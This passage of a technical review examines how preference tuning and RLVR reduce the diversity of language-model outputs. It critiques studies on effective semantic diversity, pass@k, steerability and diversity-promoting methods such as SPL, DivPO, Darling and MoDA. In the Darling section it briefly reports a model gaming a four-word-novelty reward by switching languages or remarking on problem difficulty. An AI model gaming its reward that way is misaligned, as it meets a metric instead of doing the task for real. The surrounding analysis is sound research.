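The opposing view is that the penalty is a training aid. It stops the model from drifting into nonsense that the reward model overrates, and it keeps enough variety during training for the model to discover better answers. Once training has found the best answer, there is nothing wrong with a model that always gives it. This view is most convincing when a model acts as an agent, for example by choosing which computer command to run, because a user who wants the task done has no reason to want a less effective command some of the time.

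Korbak and colleagues accept that people may want only the single best translation or summary, but argue that a full distribution is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is, and because choosing from many samples often gives a better result than taking the most likely one. These are good reasons to keep some variety, but not to keep the reference model's particular variety.

If the penalty is only a training aid, developers who want varied answers should include variety in the objective. The Bayesian reading leads to much the same advice, because it treats the target as a deliberate choice. Slocum and colleagues, for instance, weight entropy separately from closeness to the reference model. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the reference model gives both equally often, and the entropy weight is 1, the optimal model gives A 60% of the time.

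## How much of the lost diversity was worth keeping?

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong, off-topic or incoherent, and losing those to tuning does no harm. In programming tests, tuned models wrote a greater number of distinct programs that ran, even though their output looked less varied overall. But tuning also makes a model's correct answers more repetitive. For questions without one right answer, how much the lost variety matters depends largely on whether users can still get the missing answers by asking for them.

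### Counting only usable answers

Because most diversity metrics ignore quality, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose effective semantic diversity, which counts only usable answers. Each answer *y* has a validity *V*(*y*), which is 1 if the answer is good enough to use and 0 otherwise, and a meaning *S*(*y*). For *K* answers to one prompt, the score is the number of different meanings among the valid answers, divided by *K*:

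$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big|\{S(y_k):\;V(y_k)=1\}\big|}{K}$$

Suppose two models each write 32 programs. Ten of the first model's programs work, and these do nine different things, so it scores 9/32, or 0.28. Thirty of the second model's programs work, and these do fifteen different things, so it scores 15/32, or 0.47. The second model offers more working programs to choose from, although its working programs repeat each other more.

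Those repeats don't prove that the second model has a narrower range. Any model repeats itself more as the number of valid samples grows, because it starts to run out of new ideas. To compare valid programs fairly, Shypula and colleagues use the share of pairs that differ in meaning. For the first model, 44 of the 45 pairs of valid programs differ, or 98%. If each of the second model's fifteen programs appears twice, 420 of its 435 pairs differ, or 97%, which is practically the same. But if one program appears sixteen times and the other fourteen appear once each, only 72% of pairs differ, and the second model really does favour one idea. (As printed, the pairwise formula also counts a valid and an invalid program as different, so it is only suitable for sets of valid programs.)

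Dividing by *K* makes every failed sample count against the model. This is reasonable when a person has to read all the answers, but programs that crash are easy to discard automatically, and then the compute used for sampling matters more. In tests with 32 samples per prompt, Shypula and colleagues found that larger models generally had higher effective diversity, while small ones, down to about 500 million parameters, often produced the largest number of distinct valid programs per parameter. They warn that small models might run out of new programs sooner if sampling continued.

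### Programs and stories

Shypula and colleagues chose programs for their main experiment so that they wouldn't need one language model to judge another. They adapted 108 prompts from programming contests, keeping the input format and removing the task. One prompt, for example, specifies lists of four real numbers and lets the model decide what to do with them. A program counts as valid if it runs without an error and returns something on every test input. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same outputs on every test input.

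This test is objective, but it sets a low standard. A function that returns the first number in each list is valid, and one that returns the second number counts as a new meaning. Two quite different algorithms count as one meaning if they calculate the same average. The score therefore measures how many different working functions a model writes, but not whether anyone would want them.

The experiment covered base models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families and tuned versions of them. Many of the tuned versions came from Tulu, an open project that publishes separate models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers prompted each model in three styles and compared average scores across all 108 tasks. They report differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A value above 0.8 usually counts as large.

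| Change from SFT, in Cohen's *d* | After reinforcement learning | After DPO or reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of valid programs | 3.19 | 0.97 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 2.49 | 0.77 |
| Embedding distance, all programs | −2.29 | −1.86 |
| Pairs that differ in meaning, valid programs only | −3.12 | −1.31 |

Preference tuning raised the effective diversity of the generated programs because many more of them ran, although embedding distance alone would suggest that it made the models less useful for generating varied programs. Among the programs that ran, the tuned models wrote more that did the same thing. Variety in wording and structure did not differ significantly between the tuned and untuned models' valid programs, so the narrowing was in what the programs computed. The tuned model is still the better choice for someone who wants many different working programs.

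The large effect of reinforcement learning calls for some caution. Cohen's *d* is calculated here using the spread between averages for whole models and prompt styles, so a large *d* doesn't necessarily mean many more programs. The Tulu models trained with reinforcement learning had already been through DPO, and their effective diversity was not significantly different from that of the DPO versions. DPO alone raised effective diversity over SFT by only 0.39, which was not statistically significant, but that comparison includes the older Tulu 2 models. The table therefore can't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself.

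For stories, no program can check the quality or the meaning. Shypula and colleagues used 100 prompts from WritingPrompts and had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a pair is

$$V(y_1)\;V(y_2)\;\big(1-\mathrm{Sim}(y_1,y_2)\big)$$

Two excellent but similar stories (quality 0.9, similarity 0.8) score 0.16, which is lower than the 0.22 for two mediocre but less similar ones (quality 0.6, similarity 0.4). A large gain in quality therefore doesn't always make up for a loss of variety.

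The study reports that effective diversity also rose for stories, by 0.96 from SFT to DPO and by 2.76 from SFT to reinforcement learning. Its detailed scores don't support this. On a scale from 0 to 100, effective diversity averages 19.4 for the SFT models and 18.7 for the matching models after reinforcement learning, and it fell in five of the nine comparisons. In the comparison between SFT and DPO, both average 16.9. For the largest Tulu 3 model, prompted without examples, reinforcement learning raised average quality from 68 to 92 but cut the average difference between stories from 57 to 21. Effective diversity fell from 23 to 16.

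These scores suggest that SFT and preference tuning do about equally well on stories. Most of the Tulu models did better than their base models, but Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models did worse than theirs at both sizes and with all three prompt styles. Shypula and colleagues' claim that preference tuning increases usable variety is therefore well supported for simple programs but poorly supported for fiction.

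### How much narrowing remains among correct answers?

Karouzos and colleagues studied the same problem in Olmo 3, using tasks with answers that a program can check. For each model, they measured the average embedding distance between answers to a prompt, first over all 16 answers and then over only the correct ones. If tuning had only removed errors, the second figure would hardly change. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average distance over all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model. Over correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The falls were 0.121 and 0.085, so about 70% of the loss remained after excluding errors.

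The table shows the shares that Karouzos and colleagues report next to shares calculated this way from their average scores for the finished models. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of programming problems.

| Task | Reported share of the loss that persisted | Share from the finished models' scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.4% | 91–95% |
| Three sets of maths problems | 57–64% | 60–71% |
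| MBPP | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct) |

The figures roughly agree except on MBPP, where errors account for about 38% of the Instruct model's lost diversity and narrowing for the other 62%, so Karouzos and colleagues may have swapped the two percentages. Their measure of program structure also suggests substantial narrowing on MBPP. The average structural difference between correct programs was 0.93 for the base model, 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval it was 0.59 for both the base model and Instruct, and 0.53 for Think.

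The HumanEval result is the least certain. The calculation needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, and the base model rarely produced two. Its reported success rate is 1.6% in one set of results and 18% in another. The problems it did solve twice were probably easy ones with an obvious solution, so its correct programs may look more alike than they would across the full set. Every task has this selection bias to some degree, because each model's correct answers come from a different set of prompts.

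IFEval counts an answer as correct if it follows instructions such as a word limit. A rambling answer of the right length passes, so part of the 83% could still be variety that nobody wants. The standard is stricter for the maths problems in GSM8K, but there was less variety to lose. The effective number of different correct answers, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 1.7 in the base model to 1.3 in the Think model. That loss might matter to a student who wants a second explanation, but not to someone who only needs the final number.

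### Voting over many answers

Lost variety could also make repeated sampling less useful. Majority voting, a common technique, samples several answers and returns the most frequent one. With 16 answers to each GSM8K problem, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%. It raised the finished Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think's near-identical correct answers. This can't be the direct cause, because a vote counts only final answers, and every correct solution to a GSM8K problem ends in the same number. The benefit of voting depends on whether a model's errors vary. If a model answers each question correctly on 56% of attempts and scatters its errors over many wrong numbers, the right number will almost always win the vote. Voting would not help a model that is also 56% accurate but gives the same number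 every time it attempts a given question, because it would always get the same 44 questions out of 100 wrong.

Think also had little room to improve, since it was already right 93% of the time. Even with 16 votes, the base model did worse than Think did with one attempt, so its variety did not make up for its errors.

A fairer comparison uses models with similar accuracy. On algebra problems from the MATH benchmark, a base model trained only by reinforcement learning on maths and the Think model with its reasoning turned off were both right about 49% of the time. Voting raised accuracy by 15 points for the first and 7 for the second. The first model's correct answers were about twice as varied, but so were its answers overall, which fits the explanation based on varied errors. The two models were also trained quite differently, so variety may not be the only reason for the difference.

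Voting can lower accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, voting lowered Think's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9%. Karouzos and colleagues present this as a harm of collapsed diversity, but the much more varied base model lost nearly as much, falling from 10.0% to 8.6%.

### Finding one correct answer

Where a program can recognise a correct answer, users don't need a vote. The relevant measure is then pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. These are the Olmo models' results for one attempt and for 16:

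| Task | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH, algebra | 50.0% → 75.6% | 70.8% → 81.2% | 76.8% → 78.8% |
| MBPP | 23.9% → 54.0% | 37.8% → 53.2% | 44.1% → 58.0% |
| HumanEval | 1.6% → 14.0% | 81.2% → 98.2% | 87.7% → 95.7% |

Extra attempts helped the base model most on algebra and MBPP, but at 16 attempts it did not beat either tuned model on algebra and was only slightly ahead of Instruct on MBPP. Within 16 attempts, the tuned models seldom missed a solution because of their lost variety. The exception was TruthfulQA, where the base model found a correct answer to 28.5% of the questions, compared with about 19% for each tuned model.

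Instruct overtook Think on algebra and HumanEval when both had 16 attempts. Karouzos and colleagues again attribute this to Think repeating its solutions, but Think's HumanEval programs were more diverse than Instruct's by average embedding distance (0.117 against 0.093). A general diversity score evidently doesn't predict well whether another attempt will solve a problem that earlier attempts didn't.

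### The dispute over hundreds of attempts

A related dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the main kind used for Olmo 3. In RLVR a program checks the answers, so it isn't preference tuning. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models overtake RLVR models when both get many attempts, and argued from this that RLVR doesn't extend a model's reasoning ability beyond that of the base model.

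Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but dispute the conclusion. They trained Alibaba's maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average success on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% for a single attempt, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The later training therefore lost some rarely found solutions with almost no gain in reliability.

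Their explanation starts from the earlier formula for repeated sampling, in which *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. Its slope shows how much a small increase in *p* can raise pass@*k*:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\Big[1-(1-p)^k\Big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, and its true success rate is 1/8, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already so close to 1 that further training can't noticeably raise it. But training continues to reward the solutions the model finds most often, which narrows its answers. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered it, and the decline grew with the success rate.

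This is good evidence that RLVR doesn't have to reduce pass@256, and that the choice of training problems affects it. The explanation goes a little too far in treating any problem with one observed success as already solved. A model that solves a problem on 0.5% of attempts has about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, but its pass@256 is only 72%. A large training set of hard problems will contain some problems like this, where further training could help.

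Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Some changes in both directions would appear even if the same model were tested twice, because a model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem succeeds at least once in only about half of all sets of 256 attempts.

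A high pass@256 may also reflect lucky guesses. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 1 to 100, 256 random guesses will include it 92% of the time, and the problem will count as solved if only the final number is checked. Because of this, and because few users will take hundreds of samples, a decline in pass@256 is weak evidence of a practical loss. Such a decline matters most in mathematical research or programming, where one verified solution can justify many failed attempts.

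### Several views in one answer

The studies of correct answers don't show how much of the diversity lost on questions about values or taste was worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues found some of their largest losses of diversity on PRISM, the set of conversations about contested topics, but they couldn't separate good answers from bad ones there as they had with maths and code.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) explain such losses more favourably in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They argue that a tuned model puts several views into one answer where a base model would spread them over many. A model shows distributional pluralism if its answers give different views in proportion to how common those views are, and Overton pluralism if each answer covers the range of reasonable views.

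Suppose a base model suggests one of six stain removers in each answer, while a tuned model lists the same four every time. Average embedding distance will show a severe loss of variety. But someone who reads one answer now learns about four methods instead of one, while someone who asks repeatedly, or a large group of people who each ask once, will see four methods instead of six. A score that compares whole answers can't measure either the benefit or the loss. Wright and colleagues' method of counting separate claims could measure both, but they applied it only to instruction-trained models, so their results include no comparison with a base model.

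The argument works best for information and opinions, which fit into a list or a balanced discussion. It doesn't apply to fiction, because a single short story can't have ten different plots. It is also weaker when a person wants the strongest case for one view, since an answer that covers five views has little space for each.

How much variety a model should keep depends on the request, as Jain and colleagues argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. A maths problem needs the same final answer every time but may benefit from different methods. A request for a story leaves much more open, including the plot and setting. The finished Think model kept 38% of the diversity on average over 15 unlike tasks. An average like this combines losses that users would welcome with losses that they would regret.

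Even within one task, the right amount of diversity can depend on the user. A model judge preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time, although they were much less varied. Someone who wants one good story is better off with a tuned model, but a writer looking for ten different premises might not be. A judge that compares one pair of stories at a time doesn't measure how much a model's stories differ from each other.

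### Can a prompt bring back a lost perspective?

Losing variety in default answers does less harm if users can recover it with a simple instruction. A model that usually suggests recipes with meat is still useful to a vegan if it changes its suggestions when the user mentions being vegan. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of narrowing on this basis. Default collapse is when a model nearly always expresses one perspective if the prompt doesn't ask for any. Loss of steerability is when it no longer reliably adopts another perspective when told to.

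They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six such pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model towards one value and another towards its opposite. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. Most tests used new questions, including some about work and family, topics the training had left out.

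As training continued, the models increasingly chose the trained side by default, as intended. But they also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt described it and told them to follow it. Both effects appeared with SFT, DPO and RLHF, and extended to work and family. With DPO and RLHF, the models' ability to follow such prompts fell further when the KL penalty was weaker.

A question counted as steerable only if the model picked the matching option both when told to follow one side and when told to follow the other. A model that always picks the trained side therefore scores zero, even though it gives the requested answer half the time. Models stayed steerable longer in free-form answers. Some that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened this ability too.

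Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models could still recognise the opposing view. They showed a model both answers and a description of one side, and asked which answer expressed that side. Recognition and steerability declined together, and in most cases where steering failed, recognition failed too. Models less often refused outright to follow an instruction they understood.

They next took the fully trained Llama models, which scored near zero on both tests, and trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. Both scores rose above 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained defaults. Dierking and colleagues note that the recognition and steering prompts use similar wording, so part of the recovery may come from practice on a closely related task.

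Such a quick recovery suggests that the models had kept their knowledge of the opposing values. The one-sided training may have taught them to select a certain kind of option regardless of the question, which would make them fail both tests. This would also explain why they could still argue for the other side after they had stopped choosing it. But the perspective is still unavailable to users who can only prompt the model, not retrain it.

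These experiments show that one-sided training can damage steerability, but not how much damage ordinary preference tuning does. Dierking and colleagues trained on one side of one disagreement at a time, while commercial developers combine many goals and kinds of data. Kirsten and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues both found that prompting finished models seems to recover only part of the missing variety. Neither group tested the corresponding base models in the same way, so it isn't clear whether tuning had removed the answers that were still missing or the models had never been likely to give them.

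## Can a method score well and keep its outputs varied?

Several methods produce more varied answers than ordinary preference tuning, at the same or a higher preference score. They change the training objective, the preference pairs, the reward, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or only the prompt. The improvement looks real, but its size is uncertain because researchers often measured diversity with nearly the same metric they trained on. Pushing for very high diversity tends to lower quality.

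### A separate weight for variety

In a method called Soft Preference Learning (SPL), Slocum and colleagues give the KL penalty's two aims, variety and closeness to the reference model, separate weights. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)+\alpha H(\pi)+\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Here alpha is the weight on entropy, *H*, and beta is the weight on closeness to the reference model. The best model under this objective is

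$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\;e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

If alpha equals beta, this is the ordinary KL-penalised optimum. The second weight matters most when the reference model has a strong habit that people don't share. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, but 60% of people prefer B:

| Alpha | Beta | How often the best model gives B |
|---:|---:|---:|
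| 0.1 | 0.1 (ordinary penalty) | 86.5% |
| 1 | 1 (ordinary penalty) | 14.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 71.7% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 54.6% |

With a single weight, a developer must choose between exaggerating the majority's preference and copying the reference model's tendencies. Using two weights, with a high alpha and a low beta, comes close to the actual 60%.

If beta is fixed, increasing alpha changes the optimum in the same way as raising the probability of every complete answer to the power β/α and rescaling. Slocum and colleagues therefore call α/β a global temperature. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, which can change how whole answers rank by probability. Suppose an answer can start in two ways, with probabilities of 55% and 45%. After the first start, one good continuation has a probability of 50%, and fifty bad ones have 1% each. After the second start, there are two good continuations,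 at 55% and 45%. The most likely answer with the first start has a probability of 27.5%, compared with 24.8% for the most likely answer with the second. At an ordinary temperature of 2, the first falls to 6.5% while the second stays at about 25%, because most of the probability after the first start now goes to the fifty bad continuations. A global temperature of 2 makes the probabilities of all the answers more even but keeps their order.

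An ordinary sampler can't apply a global temperature exactly, because at each token it would need to know the total weight of every possible way to continue. SPL trains the model towards the flatter distribution instead. It can do so without reinforcement learning, by using a modified DPO loss:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

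Slocum and colleagues tested SPL on Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained on preferences for helpful and harmless replies. They kept beta at 0.1 and varied the global temperature from 1 to 11. They compared SPL mainly with DPO at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5, and also with DPO using three rules for discarding unlikely tokens, which allow higher temperatures. One of these rules, min-p, drops every token that is less than a tenth as likely as the most likely token.

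The three quality measures were win rate on Arena-Hard, the score of a separate reward model, and closeness to the reference model. Of the three diversity measures, one used embeddings and two used ratings by GPT-4o-mini. In all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, SPL gave more diversity than DPO with ordinary temperature at the same quality. It beat every sampling rule in only six. SPL rewards entropy, so none of the diversity measures was its training target. Arena-Hard consists largely of programming and business requests, so it tests quality outside the training domain. The main diversity scores, however, come from the same kind of prompt as the training data.

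Increasing diversity eventually lowered quality with SPL too. One likely reason is that there are so many bad answers. Suppose a million bad answers are each a hundred million times less likely than one good answer, so that together they appear about 1% of the time. At a global temperature of 2, each is only ten thousand times less likely, and together they outweigh the good answer by a hundred to one. The trained models stayed mostly coherent even at the highest settings, which is much better than this example would suggest, so they were probably still far from the theoretical optimum. But some of their answers were muddled. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, a model trained with SPL at a global temperature of 2 wrote three sentences, with an estranged brother whose part is hard to follow.

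SPL also helped with repeated attempts at hard maths problems, though less consistently than its average suggests. For this test, Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral model on a broad set of preferences and sampled 128 solutions to each problem. They used 200 problems from each of two datasets:

| Solved within 128 attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, global 1.1 | SPL, global 1.2 |
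|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K, hard problems | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, hard problems | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
| GSM8K, medium problems | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| MATH, medium problems | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

SPL had the best result on hard problems in both GSM8K and MATH, but at a different setting for each, and its best setting for MATH did worse than standard DPO on GSM8K. Standard DPO was best on medium problems. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling to both methods, DPO did better on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did better on hard MATH problems. A developer who can choose a good sampling rule therefore gains less from SPL than the comparison with ordinary temperature sampling suggests.

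Changing the type of divergence is another way to alter the objective. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, so it heavily penalizes dropping any of them. Wang and colleagues (2023) built versions of DPO that range from the usual penalty to forward KL. Slocum and colleagues used seven of these as baselines and report that SPL always performed competitively or better. GX-Chen and colleagues' objection that forward KL can still have a narrow optimum also applies here.

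### Preference pairs that favour unusual answers

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the DPO loss but chooses the preference pairs differently. For each prompt, it samples several answers from the model, scores their quality and measures how unusual each one is. It then picks the most unusual good answer as the winner and the most ordinary poor answer as the loser. If most good answers to the wine-stain question recommend detergent and one recommends salt, the salt answer becomes the winner, whereas standard pairs would probably have favoured detergent.

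*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* used DivPO as a baseline, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model. DivPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 31.9% to 43.5%, while GRPO raised it to 48.7%. The number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench fell from 5.28 to 4.34 with DivPO and to 2.08 with GRPO. DivPO kept much more variety than GRPO but gained less in win rate, so it may simply trade off variety and win rate differently.

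*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tested DivPO on Qwen3-8B, a model that can answer with or without written reasoning. Without reasoning, DivPO doubled the average embedding distance between answers to open-ended prompts, from 0.13 to 0.27, and average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 66.2%. With reasoning, the distance rose only from 0.14 to 0.20, and accuracy fell from 75.8% to 71.7%.

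Both studies propose methods that compete with DivPO and use metrics suited to those methods, so their comparisons probably don't overstate DivPO's performance. But neither study's main results include ordinary DPO trained on the same prompts, so it isn't clear how much of DivPO's effect comes from choosing unusual winners and how much from DPO itself.

### Rewarding good answers that differ

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* proposes a method called Darling, short for diversity-aware reinforcement learning. It changes the reward in GRPO as follows:

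1. The model samples eight answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores the quality of each.
2. A classifier compares every pair of answers and decides whether they are equivalent.
3. Each answer gets a diversity score, which is the share of the other answers that differ from it.
4. Training multiplies the quality reward by the diversity score, subtracts the group average, and reinforces the answers that come out above it.

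For example, four answers to the wine-stain question might include two that recommend detergent (quality 6 each), one that recommends salt (5) and one that recommends vinegar (3). If the reward is quality alone, the average is 5, so training reinforces detergent, leaves salt unchanged and discourages vinegar. The diversity scores are ⅔ for each detergent answer and 1 for each of the others. Multiplying quality by diversity gives rewards of 4, 4, 5 and 3. The average is now 4, so training reinforces salt, leaves detergent unchanged and still discourages vinegar.

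The researchers chose multiplication to avoid putting two rewards on a common scale. But multiplying makes the result depend on where the quality scale has its zero, which preference data don't determine. If every quality reward in the example were 10 points higher, the combined rewards would be about 10.7, 10.7, 15 and 13. Training would then reinforce the poor vinegar answer and discourage both detergent answers.

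The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a log of real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o judged the win rates:

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
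| Darling | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

In the headline comparison, Darling scores 6.5 points higher than standard GRPO on AlpacaEval. But Darling also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can magnify noise when the rewards in a group are close together. Compared with a version of GRPO that also omits this step, Darling gains only 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and less than one on creative writing, so most of the apparent gain in quality does not come from diversity. The gain in diversity is still very large. Darling kept all the variety of the starting model, while both versions of GRPO lost more than half. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern, with 4.26 distinct answers after Darling and 2.31 after GRPO.

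The size of this gain may be inflated because the metric closely resembles the training target. Darling's classifier learned from the same human labels as the classifier that scores NoveltyBench. The two methods differed much less in their share of distinct four-word sequences, at 96.0% for Darling and 92.8% for GRPO, but almost any set of answers scores highly on that measure, which leaves little room for a difference.

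*Forty Shades of Blue* provides better evidence. It retrained Darling on Qwen3-8B and measured variety by embedding distance. With the original training recipe, average distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.22 to 0.34, so the increase in variety doesn't depend on the classifier, but the quality score fell from 4.58 to 4.00. With a different mixture of training prompts, quality rose to 5.24, but distance reached only 0.28. These results come from a competing team, but they suggest Darling doesn't improve both quality and diversity in every setting.

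In one published example, a model's answers became more varied but followed the user's instructions less well, a decline that these scores can hide. The user asks for a single shop for leather wallets and adds that they don't want to hear the whole thought process. The 70B model originally answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with Darling, it suggested Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each, but every answer came with a long explanation.

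The choice of diversity measure inside the reward also matters. Replacing the classifier with a count of four-word runs that no other answer contained left win rates on open-ended prompts about the same, but reduced the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench to 3.59. In maths training, the model raised its score on this simpler measure by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. A classifier trained on maths solutions worked better there. On four recent competitions, Qwen3-4B solved 26.9% of problems on a single attempt with Darling and 23.4% with GRPO. Within 128 attempts, it solved 61.0% with Darling and 53.4% with GRPO. A program checked these answers, so the test uses no preference score, but it provides a measure of useful variety that was not the training target.

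Darling's tests outside its training domain are limited. The model improved on EQ-Bench, a creative-writing test, without specific training for it. But ChatGPT users often ask for creative writing, so the WildChat sample probably contained many similar requests.

### One model with several roles

Methods that make a model's outputs more varied on every prompt can be a nuisance when there is only one right answer. MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment), the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, is meant to let the user choose when outputs vary. During training, the same model receives each prompt six times, each time with a different system instruction, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how they should differ. Users can then turn the roles on when they want several ideas and leave them out when they want one answer.

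The reward for answer *i* is

$$R_i=\lambda_q\,q_i+\lambda_d\,g_i\,\min_{j\neq i}\frac{1-\cos(e_i,e_j)}{2}+\text{penalties}$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is a quality reward with an upper limit, *e<sub>i</sub>* is the answer's embedding, and *g<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer is good enough and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises excessive length, the wrong language and bad formatting. The diversity term uses the distance to the most similar of the other five answers, so a set of five near-copies and one outlier gets little diversity reward.

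The quality threshold for a prompt is based on the scores of five answers from the original model. It equals the lowest score plus a fraction of the difference between the highest score and the average. If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 3.5. An answer can therefore earn the diversity reward even if it scores below the original model's average of 5. Diversity had a weight of 100 and quality a weight of 1, so above the threshold a model probably gains more from varying its answers than from improving them.

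The table shows the change from Qwen3-8B to MoDA, with average embedding distance as the measure of variety:

| Test | Variety, no reasoning | Quality, no reasoning | Variety, with reasoning | Quality, with reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NoveltyBench | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| HypoBench (scientific hypotheses) | 0.14 → 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 | 0.16 → 0.88 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
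| PreScience (ideas for follow-up papers) | 0.16 → 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 | 0.14 → 0.19 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

Only NoveltyBench without reasoning shows an improvement in both quality and diversity. Repeated answers earn no credit in its official quality score, so even that gain in quality may come from more varied answers rather than better ones. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. Quality on NoveltyBench rose for Llama but fell from 4.14 to 2.70 for GLM, partly because GLM had started to add needless introductions.

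The results with reasoning suggest that the method can make answers too varied. On held-out open-ended prompts from Jiang and colleagues' collection, the average distance between answers to the same prompt rose from 0.14 to 0.91. In Jiang and colleagues' data, answers to entirely different prompts were 0.8 to 0.9 apart. The two studies may have used different embedding models, but a distance this large suggests that many of the answers had little to do with the question.

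*Forty Shades of Blue* nevertheless reports that MoDA beats every baseline on both quality and diversity for these prompts. The comparison measures diversity with the roles on but uses benchmark accuracy with the roles off as its measure of quality. In a separate set of results, accuracy was 71.6% with the roles on and 73.2% with them off, so the roles may lower accuracy only slightly. But the model in those results had a distance of only 0.26 on the open-ended prompts, probably because it had less training, and the drop in accuracy may not be as small for the more varied model.

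Benchmark accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.2% with the roles off and without reasoning. More than four-fifths of that increase came from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. The original model scored 48.4% and 22.2% on those tests without reasoning, but 70.9% and 64.9% with it. When both models used reasoning, the gain in benchmark accuracy was one point, so the method seems to preserve ability more than improve it.

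The main diversity score is again close to the training target, because it and the reward both use distances between sentence embeddings. A separate classifier, trained to recognise answers with different content, gave a smaller increase on the open-ended prompts, from 0.40 to 0.47.

Comparing versions of the method, the threshold seems essential, while having six roles adds fairly little. Adding the role instructions to the untrained model raised average distance only from 0.132 to 0.145. Training for diversity alone raised it to 0.993, but accuracy with the roles on fell to 10.7%. Training on the sum of quality and diversity, without a threshold, worked moderately well at one diversity weight and failed badly at a weight ten times higher. Training every answer under a single role gave a distance of 0.239 and an accuracy of 69.9%, compared with 0.257 and 71.6% for six roles.

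MoDA has the most informative tests outside the training domain, because HypoBench and PreScience differ greatly from its training prompts. Variety increased as much on HypoBench's hypotheses as on familiar prompts, but hardly at all on PreScience's ideas for papers. Quality fell on both. The scoring may explain part of the fall on PreScience, because it rewards similarity to the follow-up paper that scientists actually wrote and gives little credit to other good ideas.

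The sample outputs contain both useful variety and plain mistakes. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, MoDA named 40 different shades, while the original model named 18. But when asked for a random chess reply to White's first move, one of the six roles gave a second move for White.

### Less narrowing during SFT

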